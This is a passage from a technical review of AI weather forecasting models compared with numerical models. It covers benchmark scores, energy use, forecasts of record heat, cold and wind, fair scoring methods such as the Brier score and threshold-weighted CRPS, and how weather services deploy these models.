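| Pangu-Weather | 16 days on 192 chips for each of four networks | a day in 1.4 seconds |
| GraphCast | about 4 weeks on 32 chips | ten days in under a minute |

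The developers measured these times themselves, on chips of different speeds. *RealBench* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) timed several models on the same type of chip. A ten-day forecast took about 25 seconds with AIFS, 30 with Pangu-Weather, 35 with GraphCast and 51 with FengWu.

Pathak and colleagues estimated the energy use of numerical forecasting from a published figure for ECMWF's ensemble on its former 18 km grid. A 15-day forecast with 51 members occupied 1,530 dual-processor supercomputer nodes for 82 minutes. At that rate, they estimated, 100 one-day forecasts would use 271 megajoules, or about 75 kilowatt-hours. FourCastNet would need about 22 kilojoules on an equally fine grid, some 12,000 times less. The comparison is rough because they extrapolated FourCastNet's energy use to the finer grid, and because the numerical model calculates many more quantities at many more heights.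 Even if the ratio were a hundred times too high, FourCastNet would still use about 120 times less energy.

Training FourCastNet took about as much energy as a single ten-day ECMWF forecast with 50 members, so using it in place of one such forecast roughly makes up for the energy spent on training. Training Pangu-Weather's four networks took about 12,000 chip-days in total on slower chips, compared with about 43 for FourCastNet. These figures leave out the computing needed to produce ERA5 and the analysis from which each forecast starts.

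Forecasts that take little computing can also be run more often. WeatherNext 3 uses the latest satellite images to start a new forecast every hour instead of every six hours. According to Rasp and colleagues, this adds two to three hours of lead time for rain early in the forecast, which matters for storms that develop quickly.

### Checking forecasts against weather stations

Most of these scores treat an analysis or ERA5 as the truth. *WeatherBench 2* (2023), a widely used set of tests for AI models, relies on ERA5 and discusses the limits of doing so. ERA5 represents pressure patterns and upper-air winds well, but near the surface it can differ considerably from observations. The problem is worst for rain, because ERA5 does not take in rainfall measurements directly. *WeatherReal* (Jin, Weyn and colleagues, 2024) also found large differences in temperature, wind and cloud near the ground,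 and built a benchmark from station data in response.

Stations have their own faults. They are dense in Europe and North America and sparse elsewhere, their quality varies, and a thermometer in a valley may not represent the 28 km grid square around it.

RealBench is the broadest test of AI models against station observations so far. Li and colleagues ran eight models on the weather of 2025, a year outside all the models' training data, and compared the forecasts with ERA5, ECMWF's operational analyses and observations from 11,539 stations. The table gives the RMSE for air temperature two metres above the ground, in °C.

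| Model | Day 1, ERA5 | Day 1, stations | Day 10, ERA5 | Day 10, stations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FengWu | 0.71 | 2.29 | 2.28 | 3.90 |
| FuXi | 0.71 | 2.29 | 2.31 | 3.90 |
| AIFS | 0.72 | 2.28 | 2.60 | 4.16 |
| GraphCast | 0.70 | 2.33 | 2.75 | 4.28 |
| Pangu-Weather | 0.85 | 2.46 | 3.25 | 4.74 |

Day-1 errors are about three times larger against stations than against ERA5, mostly because ERA5 itself differed from the stations by 2.14 °C on average in 2025. If that mismatch is independent of the forecast error, AIFS should have a station error of √(2.14² + 0.72²) = 2.26 °C, close to the 2.28 °C that Li and colleagues measured. A one-day station score therefore mostly reflects the difference between a grid square and a thermometer, which makes the models look more alike. Pangu-Weather's error was 20% larger than FengWu's against ERA5 but only 7% larger against stations.

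The ranking barely changed, however, and FengWu and FuXi were the most accurate at ten days against all three references. Some of RealBench's developers work at the Shanghai laboratory that built FengWu, but the test data and most of the models are public. Li and colleagues also conclude that accuracy falls systematically when operational analyses replace ERA5. Their figures support this for surface temperature on the first day but not for 500 hPa height, where FengWu's five-day error was slightly smaller against the operational analyses.

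RealBench includes no numerical forecast, so it cannot show whether AI models remain more accurate than numerical ones. *A Foundation Model for the Earth System* (2024) compared Microsoft's Aurora model with HRES, a numerical model, at weather stations through most of 2023. Aurora had the smaller error for wind speed at every lead time up to ten days. The temperature comparison was less fair, because Aurora started from an analysis with an extra near-surface correction that HRES did not receive.

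WeatherNext 3 was trained directly on station readings, and Rasp and colleagues tested it on stations they had kept out of training. At short lead times, its CRPS for temperature was up to 40% lower than the IFS ensemble's. Much of this advantage probably comes from learning how local conditions differ from the grid, since the IFS forecasts were corrected only for altitude. The gap would be smaller for a weather service that adjusts numerical forecasts to its own stations.

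WeatherNext 3's lead over earlier models in forecasting rain shrank as the reference data became more independent. Its CRPS was up to 60% lower than those of WeatherNext 2 and the IFS ensemble when measured against a satellite product that had also served as training data, up to 30% lower against American radar, and up to 10% lower against rain gauges. These figures are not strictly comparable, because the gauge test used 24-hour totals and the others used six-hour totals.

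### What average scores miss

Pangu-Weather had a lower average error than ECMWF's forecast for wind at 500 hPa, but it underestimated the strongest winds at that level by more. For the strongest winds near the ground, it did better than ECMWF's forecast up to about three days ahead and slightly worse after that.

RealBench contains a clearer case, in which FengWu's average temperature error ten days ahead was smaller than that of AIFS on every reference. But FengWu correctly forecast only 19% of the heatwaves in the second half of 2025, while AIFS forecast 40%. Li and colleagues counted a heatwave when the daily maximum stayed above the local 90th percentile for that time of year on at least three days in a row. Of the heatwaves FengWu forecast, 62% did not happen, against 67% for AIFS. Li and colleagues suggest that training on squared error smooths away the peaks.

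Tests can also leave out rare events. Rasp and colleagues scored the probability of rain only up to 4 mm in six hours, a rate far too low to cause a flood, because heavier rain was too rare to give reliable statistics.

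## Three views on AI forecasts of extreme weather

AI models now usually have better average scores than numerical models, but those scores barely reflect the rare days that do the most damage. Researchers hold three views on forecasting such days. Some argue that AI models already forecast extremes better, and that reports to the contrary rest on unfair comparisons. Others argue that numerical models are safer when the weather goes beyond past experience, because the physical laws they use still hold. A third group prefers to judge each hazard separately and use both kinds of model, as the main weather services do.

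### The case that AI models are already better

When the final version of GenCast appeared in December 2024, Google DeepMind's researchers told reporters that it could predict events more extreme than any in its training period, according to Axios' *New Google AI weather model beats most reliable forecast system* (2024).

Daniel Worrall, a research scientist at the company, gave some of the reasoning in *Data over Dogma*, a talk at a 2026 workshop on fluid dynamics. Worrall lists several advantages of producing many possible futures instead of one, including that it removes the blurring and makes extremes easier to model. Worrall also doubts that a weather model needs physical guarantees, and notes that Google's cyclone model is already in use without them. Next to a summary of ECMWF's numerical model, Worrall writes "Are these right?" and "What about clouds?" Numerical models do rely on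 approximate formulas for clouds and convection. On this view, their physics doesn't guarantee a correct forecast either, and models should be judged by how well their forecasts match the weather.

Statisticians have made the argument more precise. In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) object to comparing networks trained on squared error, which forecast an average, with HRES, which forecasts one possible outcome, because this "conflates the type of forecast with its quality". ECMWF's own forecasts show the same contrast on days of record heat, when HRES is usually hotter than the mean of the IFS ensemble. Both come from the same equations, so the difference is not evidence that the equations fail in extreme heat.

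Choosing the test days by their outcome also distorts the results. Suppose that on a certain kind of summer day the temperature will be 31, 33, 35, 37 or 39 °C, each with equal chance. A forecaster who knows these odds will forecast the average, 35 °C. A researcher who looks only at the days that reached 37 °C or more will find these forecasts 3 degrees too low on average. On the days that reached 39 °C, they will be 4 degrees too low. The shortfall grows with the heat even though the forecaster made no mistake.

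A rival who always forecasts 37 misses by an average of only 1 degree on days that reach 37 or more, but by 2.8 degrees over all days, against 2.4 for the first forecaster. Statisticians call this the forecaster's dilemma. If people check forecasts only after disasters, forecasters benefit from predicting disasters too often. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) therefore argue in *Beyond the record* that larger errors on records broken by wider margins do not by themselves show that a model cannot go beyond past experience.

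Researchers who hold this view have proposed two fairer tests. The first compares ensembles with ensembles and scores every day, including days without a record. Wessel and colleagues did this for heat over land in 2022 and found that two Google models beat the IFS ensemble, even for records. The second test is for models that give a single forecast. Biegert and colleagues first convert each forecast into a range of probabilities, based on what happened after similar forecasts by the same model. This corrects for consistent errors, such as always being 3 degrees too cool in hot weather, so the score depends on how well the model distinguishes hot days from ordinary ones. In most of these comparisons, GraphCast and FuXi gave more information about extremes than HRES.

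Wessel and colleagues limit their claim to the one variable and one year they tested. They leave open whether AI models can forecast tropical cyclones or extreme rain beyond the historical record. They accept that AI models may have trouble outside their training data, but say the models' forecasts of record heat were no worse than those of the IFS ensemble.

### The case for physical laws

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) make the main case for the opposite view in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*. They found that HRES forecast record heat, cold and wind more accurately than GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi.

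Their explanation is that AI models have no built-in physical principles and "essentially interpolate between observed historical weather patterns". If a town has never been hotter than 38 °C in June, the training data contain no example of a June day there at 42 °C. The equations in a numerical model have no such limit, because sinking air warms by the same law at 42 °C as at 32 °C. The further a record exceeded the old one, the more the AI models underestimated it. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign of "an implicit cap in AI forecasts around the most extreme training observation".

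They knew of the forecaster's dilemma and agreed that nobody should rely only on errors from record days, so they added other checks. The models' errors over all days were of similar size, so none of the models seemed to be scoring well on records by exaggerating extremes. They counted false alarms as well as missed records. They also selected cases by the forecasts instead of the outcomes, using only those in which both HRES and the operational version of GraphCast predicted a record. HRES still forecast records more accurately. The test even gave the AI models an advantage, because their ERA5 starting states contained more information from the future than the HRES analysis did.

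Zhang and colleagues tested only models that give a single forecast, but they expect AI ensembles to have the same limit because the ensembles learn from the same ERA5 data. According to Physics World (2026), the researchers are now testing this. They also found that the AI models tended to miss the same record-breaking events, perhaps because of their shared training data. If so, a weather service could not rely on running several of the models to catch these events.

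The argument also rests on the damage extreme events cause, which tends to be greatest when they go far beyond the weather of recent decades, because that is what communities prepare for. In *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts* (Tandon, 2026), Erich Fischer, a climate scientist at ETH Zurich and one of Zhang's co-authors, says that accurate forecasts matter most before such events because they trigger the warnings. He calls the results a "warning shot" against replacing numerical models too quickly. Sebastian Engelke, a statistician at the University of Geneva who also worked on the study, says in a press release from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT, 2026) that numerical models "remain indispensable" for the most extreme events.

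Neither Fischer nor Engelke thinks the limit is permanent. Zhang and colleagues suggest hybrid models, which put AI components inside a physical model, or adding simulated extremes to the training data. Pritchard, one of the developers of FourCastNet 3, told Fast Company Middle East that researchers can do the second by pushing a numerical model to produce especially violent weather and mixing the results with real weather in the training data.

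### Nath's tests for AI models

Shruti Nath, a researcher in the University of Oxford's physics department, is also worried about events outside the training data, but focuses on the countries with the fewest observations. Nath (2026), in *More extreme weather is coming*, writes that the analyses used for training draw mostly on observations from North America, Europe and East Asia. Africa is under-represented, though its exposure to extreme weather is among the fastest-growing. People could die if an AI model underestimates a flood there because its training data included too few examples.

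Nath is not against using AI. Poorer countries can run AI models on ordinary computers, and Oxford's work with the UN World Food Programme in Kenya, Ethiopia, Uganda and Rwanda showed that AI can improve rainfall forecasts by correcting the output of other models. But Nath wants AI to be "an information broker rather than an autonomous pilot" and proposes several safeguards:

- **Withheld events.** Developers would leave a worldwide set of "iconic" extremes out of the training data and use them only for testing. Nath's examples are Hurricane Sandy, which hit New York in 2012, and the Great Storm that southern England suffered in 1987. An event would qualify by breaking a record or being highly unusual, however well or badly anyone had forecast it.
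- **Standard tests.** Every model would go through the same procedure, because results depend heavily on the hazard, the place and the definition of an extreme.
- **Automatic flags.** The system would alert human experts whenever the weather differed greatly from anything in the model's training data.
- **Local checks.** Researchers would test and adjust global models against a region's own observations. Oxford is doing this with AfriClimate AI, an African research initiative, in a project called Forecast4Africa.

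Withholding events from training matters because ERA5 covers both of Nath's examples. A model trained on the whole archive has already learned from these storms, so a good forecast of Sandy is weak evidence of how well it would forecast a storm outside its training data.

### The case for judging each hazard separately

Results so far vary with the hazard. In a May 2026 presentation, Zhang and colleagues summed up earlier research as showing "no consistent results". AI models had forecast tropical cyclone tracks better than HRES, but operational numerical forecasts were better on intensity. AI models did well on the 2021 North American winter storm but worse than HRES on that year's Pacific Northwest heatwave. Van Velthoven and colleagues, who defend AI ensembles on record heat, found mixed results for record wind and recommend assessing each variable and model separately.

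Those who take this view want to keep both kinds of model. Leonardo Olivetti, a doctoral student at Uppsala University who has published on AI forecasting, told Tandon that some major centres already run them side by side. He advised against relying too heavily on AI models, but noted that those tested by Zhang and colleagues belong to an "older generation". Martin Schultz of the University of Cologne said the results justify the high computing costs of numerical models. The World Bank's *Four conditions for AI in weather forecasts to deliver for development* also favours hybrid solutions. It warns that private AI providers could draw money away from public agencies, which are often the only ones paying for weather observations.

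Zhang and colleagues also want both kinds of model to run in parallel, so the second and third views lead to much the same advice today. The views differ on which model to trust when the forecasts conflict. On the second view, a forecaster facing an unprecedented event should trust the numerical model until AI models have passed harder tests. On the third, the forecaster should trust whichever model has performed better on that hazard in the past, which may be the AI model for a typhoon's track and the numerical model for its winds.

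### What weather services run

ECMWF made the single-forecast version of AIFS operational in February 2025 and the ensemble version that July. Both run alongside its numerical forecasts.

The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) introduced three forecasting systems in December 2025. AIGFS gives a single forecast, and NOAA built it by training GraphCast further on NOAA's analyses. AIGEFS is an ensemble, and HGEFS pools its members with those of NOAA's numerical ensemble. At the launch, NOAA reported that AIGFS improved forecasts of cyclone tracks at longer lead times but made intensity forecasts worse.

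The China Meteorological Administration announced three AI systems in June 2024. Fenglei forecasts storms and heavy rain over the next few hours, Fengqing forecasts global weather for roughly the next two weeks, and Fengshun forecasts several weeks ahead. The Hong Kong Observatory uses models built elsewhere, including Pangu-Weather, FengWu and FuXi. Its forecasters consult them together with numerical forecasts, for instance when a typhoon approaches.

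All four services use AI models alongside numerical ones, and human forecasters still decide on warnings. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the UN's weather agency, is concerned with how AI forecasts should be evaluated before services adopt them. More than 200 experts met in Canada in October 2025 to discuss this, according to the WMO's *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence Weather Prediction* (2025).

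### What AI models take from numerical ones

Most AI models depend on numerical models, which help to produce their training data and their starting states, known as analyses. Rasp and colleagues name three weaknesses that AI models inherit as a result. Analyses have known biases, particularly for rain and surface temperature. They make only indirect use of some observations, such as images from geostationary satellites, which stay above the same point on the Earth. They are also out of date by the time they are available. The analysis for 06:00 includes observations up to 09:00 and needs about three more hours of processing, so it appears around noon. It is twelve hours old by the time the next one appears at 18:00.

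WeatherNext 3 uses satellite images directly but still needs a numerical forecast to start. For a forecast started at 14:00, it uses hourly satellite images from 08:00 to 13:00. The newest analysis is from 06:00, so the model also uses a two-hour HRES forecast from that analysis, valid at 08:00.

WeatherNext 3 also depends on numerical models for training. When ECMWF was about to change its forecasting system in May 2026, Google added nearly four months of data from trial runs of the new version to the model's training data. Google also trained the model on readings from weather stations, but this produced strong biases in places with few stations, such as the Andes and the Himalayas. Rasp and colleagues reduced these biases by adding 2,000 artificial stations for every hour of data, with temperatures taken from ERA5 and HRES. This fits Nath's concern about regions with few observations,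 since the developers had to use data from numerical models where measurements were scarce.

Other researchers are trying to remove this dependence on numerical models. Some have built networks that turn observations into an analysis. These networks could replace the numerical model at the start of a forecast, but they still learn from analyses made with numerical models. Others train networks to predict future observations directly from past ones, which could remove the numerical model from training as well. According to Rasp and colleagues, the results are promising, but most of these global models are not yet in operation or have coarser grids than numerical models.

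A model trained only on observations would not inherit the biases of an analysis, such as ERA5's weak peak winds. It would still have few examples of extremes to learn from, perhaps fewer than today's models have, because observations are sparse in many places and analyses fill the gaps.

### Where the views part

Both sides agree that a fair score needs more than errors on record days, but they disagree about what to add. Van Velthoven and colleagues show that a model can score better than the IFS ensemble mainly because it gives less weight to records that never happen, while doing no better on the records that do. Whether that makes it the better model depends on whether false alarms or missed disasters harm the user more. The choice of reference data also matters. Zhang and colleagues scored the ERA5-trained models against ERA5 and HRES against its own analysis, whereas Van Velthoven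 and colleagues scored every model against the same data and found that switching from ERA5 to ECMWF's analysis could reverse the ranking for temperature.

**Whether models can go beyond their training data.** Zhang and colleagues define a record by place and month, so a value can be a record in one town and common elsewhere. GraphCast forecast the unprecedented 2024 rain in Dubai well, and they suggest that it may have learned from similar storms in other regions. An event unprecedented anywhere in the world would be a harder test. Withholding storms from training is one way to create such a test. FourCastNet forecast the strongest tropical cyclones much worse when it was trained without such storms.

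The evidence in this dispute so far is mostly about heat, cold and wind over land. Wessel and colleagues chose temperature partly because it varies smoothly, which gives large samples. Zhang and colleagues left out rain because ERA5's rainfall data are unreliable. Neither group tested typhoons separately or looked at drought, so findings about temperature records cannot settle the dispute for these hazards.

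## Record heat, cold and wind: how to compare forecasts fairly

The claim that AI models fail when the weather goes beyond past experience rests mainly on one study. *Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2025) first appeared as a preprint, then in *Science Advances* in April 2026. By October, three other groups had examined the same question, partly with the same forecasts, and reached conclusions more favourable to AI. The results differ mostly because the studies evaluated different days, used different scores and checked the forecasts against different data.

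### The test that began the dispute

To identify weather outside the AI models' training data, Zhang and colleagues found the highest temperature, lowest temperature and strongest wind in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017, the period on which most of the tested models had trained. They did this for each calendar month at every grid point on land outside Antarctica, and counted any later value beyond these limits as a record. They kept the limits fixed because a model doesn't learn from records set after its training ends.

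For 2020, with two times a day at 244,450 grid points, this gave 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. About one case in 1,100 was a heat record. These counts overstate the sample size, since one heatwave can break records at many neighbouring points and on several days. Zhang and colleagues left that problem for later work.

The study compared HRES with GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, and with operational versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather, which start from ECMWF's analysis as a live forecast must. Only the operational GraphCast had been fine-tuned on such analyses. Over the whole of 2020, GraphCast and FuXi had a lower RMSE than HRES for temperature at most lead times, and all three AI models did better than HRES on wind. For record-breaking heat, cold and wind, however, HRES had the lowest error at almost every lead time. Its advantage was largest in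 the first few days and shrank after day five.

The result also held in 2018, when conditions in the tropical Pacific, which influence where temperature records fall, were very different from those of 2020. It held for other hours of the day, and when only the largest record of each month at each point counted. HRES also stayed ahead when Zhang and colleagues replaced the calendar month with a 31-day window around each date, which cut the number of heat records in 2020 to 90,471.

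The AI models' forecasts were mostly too cool for heat records and too warm for cold records. In two-day forecasts, their error grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the old record was broken. HRES underestimated heat and wind records only slightly, and its error on cold records hardly changed with the margin.

A warning service also needs to know whether a model predicts a record at all. Recall is the share of actual records that the model predicted, and precision is the share of predicted records that happened. The AI models predicted fewer records than ERA5 contained, so their recall was low. HRES predicted about as many records as ECMWF's analysis contained, but slightly too many heat records at short lead times.

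A model whose forecasts are always a little too cool could have low recall and still rank the days correctly. To allow for this, Zhang and colleagues shifted each model's forecasts up and down by multiples of their usual variation and recalculated precision and recall each time. At equal recall, HRES had higher precision than each of the three AI models. This is stronger evidence than the errors on record days, because a constant bias cannot explain it.

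### Why scores on record days mislead

Lerch and his co-workers gave the forecaster's dilemma its present meaning in a paper that Zhang and colleagues cite, and the arithmetic behind it is short. Suppose that the temperature in a town tomorrow will be 40 °C with a chance of 10%, and otherwise 32 °C, and that the local record is 38 °C. The forecast with the lowest expected squared error is the average, 0.1 × 40 + 0.9 × 32 = 32.8 °C. Over many such days it misses by 7.2 degrees on the hot ones and by 0.8 on the others, so its RMSE is

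√(0.1 × 7.2² + 0.9 × 0.8²) = 2.4

A second forecaster always predicts 40 °C. This is wrong by 8 degrees on nine days out of ten, so the RMSE is √(0.9 × 8²) = 7.6, about three times the first forecaster's. On record days alone, however, the second forecaster makes no error and the first is 7.2 degrees too low.

Scoring forecasts only on extreme outcomes can favour a forecaster who is biased high over a perfect one. In *Forecaster's Dilemma*, Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) simulated 10,000 cases with a perfect forecaster, who used all the available information, and an "extremist", who added 2.5 to each perfect forecast. Over all cases, the perfect forecaster's mean squared error was 0.67 and the extremist's was 6.96. Over the highest 5% of outcomes, the extremist had the lower error, 1.61 against 2.12.

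The dilemma alone does not explain why HRES did better on records. HRES behaves more like a forecaster who predicts 40 °C on one day in ten and 32 °C on the rest than one who predicts 40 °C every day. If the first forecaster picked the hot days at random, the forecast on a true record day would be 8 degrees too low nine times out of ten. The average shortfall would be 7.2 degrees, the same as for the forecast of 32.8 °C, and the RMSE would be 7.6 degrees, slightly worse.

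A sharp forecast therefore beats an average on record days only if it has some other advantage. It may contain more information about which days will be hot. It may predict extremes too often, though the counts by Zhang and colleagues show little sign of that. Or it may share the errors of the data used as the truth, which matters a great deal for temperature.

### Choosing the days by the forecast

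One way out of the dilemma is to sort days by the forecast rather than by the outcome. The days for which a good forecaster predicts 39 °C should average 39 °C. Sorting by the forecast preserves this, because it uses only what the forecaster knew beforehand. The forecaster who always says 40 °C is then judged on every day, including the nine in ten that reached only 32 °C.

Zhang and colleagues' check avoids the dilemma by including only cases in which both HRES and the operational GraphCast predicted a record. But it covers far fewer cases and leaves out every record that GraphCast failed to predict, and these are the failures a warning service fears most.

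The ranking of the models also depends on the reference data. Van Velthoven and colleagues ran a similar check for 2020 on a coarser, 1.5-degree grid, using the version of GraphCast that starts from ERA5. In 1,716 cases, both GraphCast and HRES predicted a heat record two days ahead. Measured against ERA5, the RMSE for these cases was 1.07 °C for GraphCast and 1.31 °C for HRES. Measured against ECMWF's analysis, it was 1.09 °C for GraphCast and 0.90 °C for HRES.

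### Scoring every day, with the weight on extremes

A second way out is to score all days with a formula that only reacts to the dangerous end of the scale. The simplest is the Brier score. If p is the forecast probability of a record, and o is 1 when the record falls and 0 when it does not, the score for one day is

(p − o)²

and lower is better. In the town with a 10% chance of 40 °C, an honest forecaster says 10% every day and averages 0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.09. One who never predicts a record averages 0.10, and one who always predicts it averages 0.90. Exaggeration no longer pays. The honest forecaster's skill against the one who never predicts a record is 10%, which seems small, but nobody can do better without knowing more about the individual days.

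The Brier score ignores how far a record is broken. The threshold-weighted CRPS includes it. The ordinary CRPS adds up the squared gap between forecast and outcome over all temperatures, and the weighted version starts adding only at a threshold t:

twCRPS = ∫ₜ^∞ (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz

As before, F(z) is the forecast probability of a value of z or lower, and y is the outcome. The same number results from replacing every value below t with t, in both the forecast and the outcome, and then calculating the ordinary CRPS.

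With the threshold at the old record of 38 °C, only the two degrees between 38 and 40 count in the example. The honest forecast of 10% scores 2 × 0.9² = 1.62 on a hot day and 2 × 0.1² = 0.02 on an ordinary day, an average of 0.18. Always saying 40 °C scores 0 on hot days and 2 on the others, an average of 1.80. The single forecast of 32.8 °C scores 2 on hot days and 0 on the others, an average of 0.20. The honest probabilities again have the lowest average, and the threshold cannot distort the result because it comes from past data, not from the outcome.

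Differences below the threshold do not affect this score. Forecasts of 32.8 °C and 20 °C would both have scored 0.20, so a study still needs the ordinary CRPS as well. The weighted score also gets smaller as the threshold rises, because fewer temperatures count, so researchers report it as skill against another forecast at the same threshold.

### What a single forecast is worth as a probability

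Both scores are meant for probabilities, but a deterministic model provides only one number. Past forecasts and outcomes can be used to convert that number into a probability. Suppose a model never forecasts more than 35 °C for a town. Over a year, it forecasts 35 °C on 20 days, and the temperature reaches 40 °C on 8 of them. Someone who knows this history can read a forecast of 35 °C as a 40% chance of reaching 40 °C.

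Biegert and colleagues turned this idea into a test of GraphCast, Pangu-Weather, FuXi and HRES on the weather of 2020. For each place, variable and lead time, they had 702 pairs of forecast and outcome. They used a statistical method, isotonic distributional regression, to convert each forecast into a set of probabilities. The method finds the probabilities with the lowest average CRPS, subject only to the rule that a higher forecast never means lower chances of high values. The CRPS of these probabilities is the model's "potential" CRPS. For extremes, they applied the threshold-weighted formula to the same kind of probabilities. When the threshold changed with the month, they first expressed forecasts and outcomes as differences from it.

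Like the anomaly correlation, the potential score ignores consistent errors. GraphCast beat HRES on this score at all lead times from one to ten days, with ERA5 as the reference. It did so for every kind of monthly record tested: high and low temperature, high and low pressure, strong wind and heavy rain. The models ranked almost the same for records as for ordinary weather.

The lead is a global average. For values above the local 99th percentile, Biegert and colleagues also tested whether any model was significantly better than all the others at each grid point, for each variable and lead time. In 96.9% of cases, none was. These include 3.4% in which every AI model significantly beat HRES. FuXi had the best score most often, in 28.2% of cases, followed by GraphCast with 26.3% and HRES with 19.3%.

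The operational GraphCast still beat HRES in most comparisons when ECMWF's analysis was the reference. However, this version was trained on analyses from 2016 to 2021, which include the test year. Pangu-Weather, which was not trained on that year, beat HRES mainly for record low pressure and record wind.

The conversion found the best probabilities for 2020 by using that year's outcomes, which no forecaster could have known in advance. The potential score is therefore a limit that a real forecast can approach but not beat. To see how close a real forecast could come, Biegert and colleagues fitted the conversion to 2018 and 2019 and applied it to 2020. They could do this only for Pangu-Weather and HRES, because the other models lacked forecasts for all three years. At the 1st and 99th percentiles the ranking stayed mostly the same, with Pangu-Weather generally ahead. The scores were worse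 than the potential scores, and about six times as high for extremes of pressure one day ahead.

The test failed for records because the method gives probability only to values that occurred in the years used for fitting. Those years belong to the archive that defines the records, so none of their values exceeds a record. Every converted forecast therefore gave a new record a probability of zero, and both models received the same scores.

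The study supports the conclusion that GraphCast's single forecasts contained more information about records than those of HRES. It does not show that a weather service could have extracted that information in advance. To do so, a service would need a way of converting forecasts into probabilities that gives some probability to values absent from past data.

A later study by Biegert, Allen, Lerch and Zhang applied both approaches to forecasts of record heat, cold and wind in 2022. It compared HRES with the operational versions of Pangu-Weather, GraphCast and Aurora, using the same starting data and reference for all four. Counting only observed records favoured HRES. Under the potential score, HRES was still best at short lead times but not consistently ahead after that. The AI models erred mostly by missing records, and HRES by raising false alarms. The difference in ranking came mainly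 from badly scaled forecasts and less from a failure to recognise the dangerous days.

### Ensembles against ensembles

An AI ensemble needs no conversion, because its members already give a range of outcomes. Wessel and colleagues compared two AI ensembles, the operational version of GenCast with 56 members and WeatherNext 2 with 64, with the 50-member IFS ensemble over all land in 2022. They counted a heat record when the temperature exceeded the ERA5 maximum of 1979 to 2017 for the same place, month and hour, so record warm nights also counted. All the forecasts started from ECMWF's operational analyses, which also served as the main reference.

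Most weather services statistically correct a numerical ensemble before publishing it, so Wessel and colleagues added a corrected IFS ensemble to the comparison. For each grid point and lead time, they used forecasts from 2018 and 2019 to estimate the usual error in the ensemble's average, allowing for the season, and how much too narrow its spread was. They then replaced the members with a bell-shaped distribution that had the corrected average and spread. This distribution always gives some probability to values beyond the old record.

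| | IFS ensemble | Corrected IFS ensemble | GenCast | WeatherNext 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier skill for heat records, three days ahead | baseline | 14% | 21% | 24% |
| Records hotter than every member, up to five days ahead | 39–45% | 9–16% | 11–21% | 9–17% |
| Actual records for each record forecast, three days ahead | 1.48 | 0.72 | about 0.95 | 0.97 |

About two in five heat records were hotter than every member of the IFS ensemble, so a forecaster who relied on its raw output would have had no sign of them. This happened mainly because the members were too close together. At short lead times, their spread was only 65% to 70% of the typical error of their average, while the two are about equal in a reliable ensemble. As a result, records occurred about one and a half times as often as the ensemble indicated.

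The correction removed most of the complete misses, but the corrected ensemble predicted records too often, with only 0.72 actual records for each one forecast. The share of records above every member is calculated only on record days, so the forecaster's dilemma applies to it too, and an ensemble can improve its score by being too wide. The Brier skill is better evidence because it covers all days, and it is clearly higher for both AI ensembles than for the corrected numerical one.

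The AI advantage was largest twelve hours ahead, at about 30%, and fell to between 14% and 18% after five days. It also varied by region. In forecasts of records three days ahead, WeatherNext 2 had its greatest skill over Asia, at more than 30%. GenCast was hardly better than the IFS ensemble in Australia and the southern middle latitudes, where its skill was 1% to 2%.

The heatwave of July 2022 illustrates the pattern. For London on 19 July, all the models gave similar forecasts four and a half days ahead. Closer to the day, the IFS ensemble members clustered below the temperature London reached, and at 36 and 12 hours ahead every member was too cool. The AI ensembles, especially GenCast, still assigned a substantial probability to temperatures near the observed value. For Brussels, the AI forecasts were too hot at first, while the IFS ensemble was too cool throughout.

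Van Velthoven and colleagues extended the comparison to cold and wind, with lead times of up to ten days. They tested four AI ensembles on the 1.5-degree grid, including WeatherNext 2 and a small version of GenCast, and used ERA5 as the main reference. Two days ahead, the AI ensembles had a threshold-weighted CRPS 18% to 34% lower than the IFS ensemble's for heat records and 34% to 41% lower for cold. Ten days ahead, the advantage shrank to between 2% and 10% for heat and between 9% and 17% for cold.

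The results for wind were less clear. Three of the four ensembles were 16% to 19% better than the IFS ensemble two days ahead, but the small GenCast was 29% worse. Van Velthoven and colleagues then raised the threshold beyond the old record in steps, measured in standard deviations of the yearly extremes. At two standard deviations beyond the record and ten days ahead, WeatherNext 2 was about 5% worse than the IFS ensemble on wind. For heat, the AI advantage grew as the threshold rose, but only 28 cases were left at the highest threshold, many of them perhaps from the same few heatwaves.

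They also split each gain into the part from record days and the part from all other days. For heat two days ahead, 99% of WeatherNext 2's improvement came from days without a record, when it gave a lower probability to heat that did not occur. On record days, its ordinary CRPS was 3% worse than the IFS ensemble's. The other three AI ensembles improved on both kinds of day. For the most extreme cold, all four did better on the days when it occurred. Fewer false alarms are useful because people stop heeding warnings that often prove wrong, but this benefit is separate from forecasting records better.

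### Why the ranking depends on the reference data

All these comparisons need a dataset of the actual weather, and the two usual ones, ERA5 and ECMWF's analysis, disagree about extremes. For 2022, Wessel and colleagues found 622,799 cases of record heat in ERA5 and 795,818 in ECMWF's analysis, but only 317,268 in both. The same forecast of record heat can therefore be correct when checked against one dataset and a false alarm when checked against the other.

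Most of the disagreement comes from steady differences between ERA5 and ECMWF's analysis, rather than from that year's weather. ERA5 comes from an older version of ECMWF's model on a 31 km grid, and the analysis from a newer version on a 9 km grid, which resolves mountains and coasts better. All the studies took the old records from ERA5, because no equally long archive of analyses exists, so a steady difference between the two datasets looks like a change in the weather. Over the tropical Atlantic, air temperatures in the analysis are high enough to break ERA5's heat records almost every month. Over tropical land the analysis tends to be cooler, and the March 2022 heatwave in India and Pakistan looks weak in it. The gap is largest for wind. For 2020, Zhang and colleagues counted 53,345 wind records in ERA5 and 338,235 in the analysis.

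An AI model learns the systematic tendencies of the dataset it trained on. Suppose that in some town the analysis is always one degree cooler than ERA5. On an afternoon when ERA5 shows 40.5 °C and the analysis shows 39.5 °C, a perfect model trained on ERA5 forecasts 40.5 °C and a perfect model trained on the analysis forecasts 39.5 °C. Each model has no error when scored against its own training dataset and an error of one degree when scored against the other. If the old record was 40 °C, only the model trained on ERA5 forecasts a new one.

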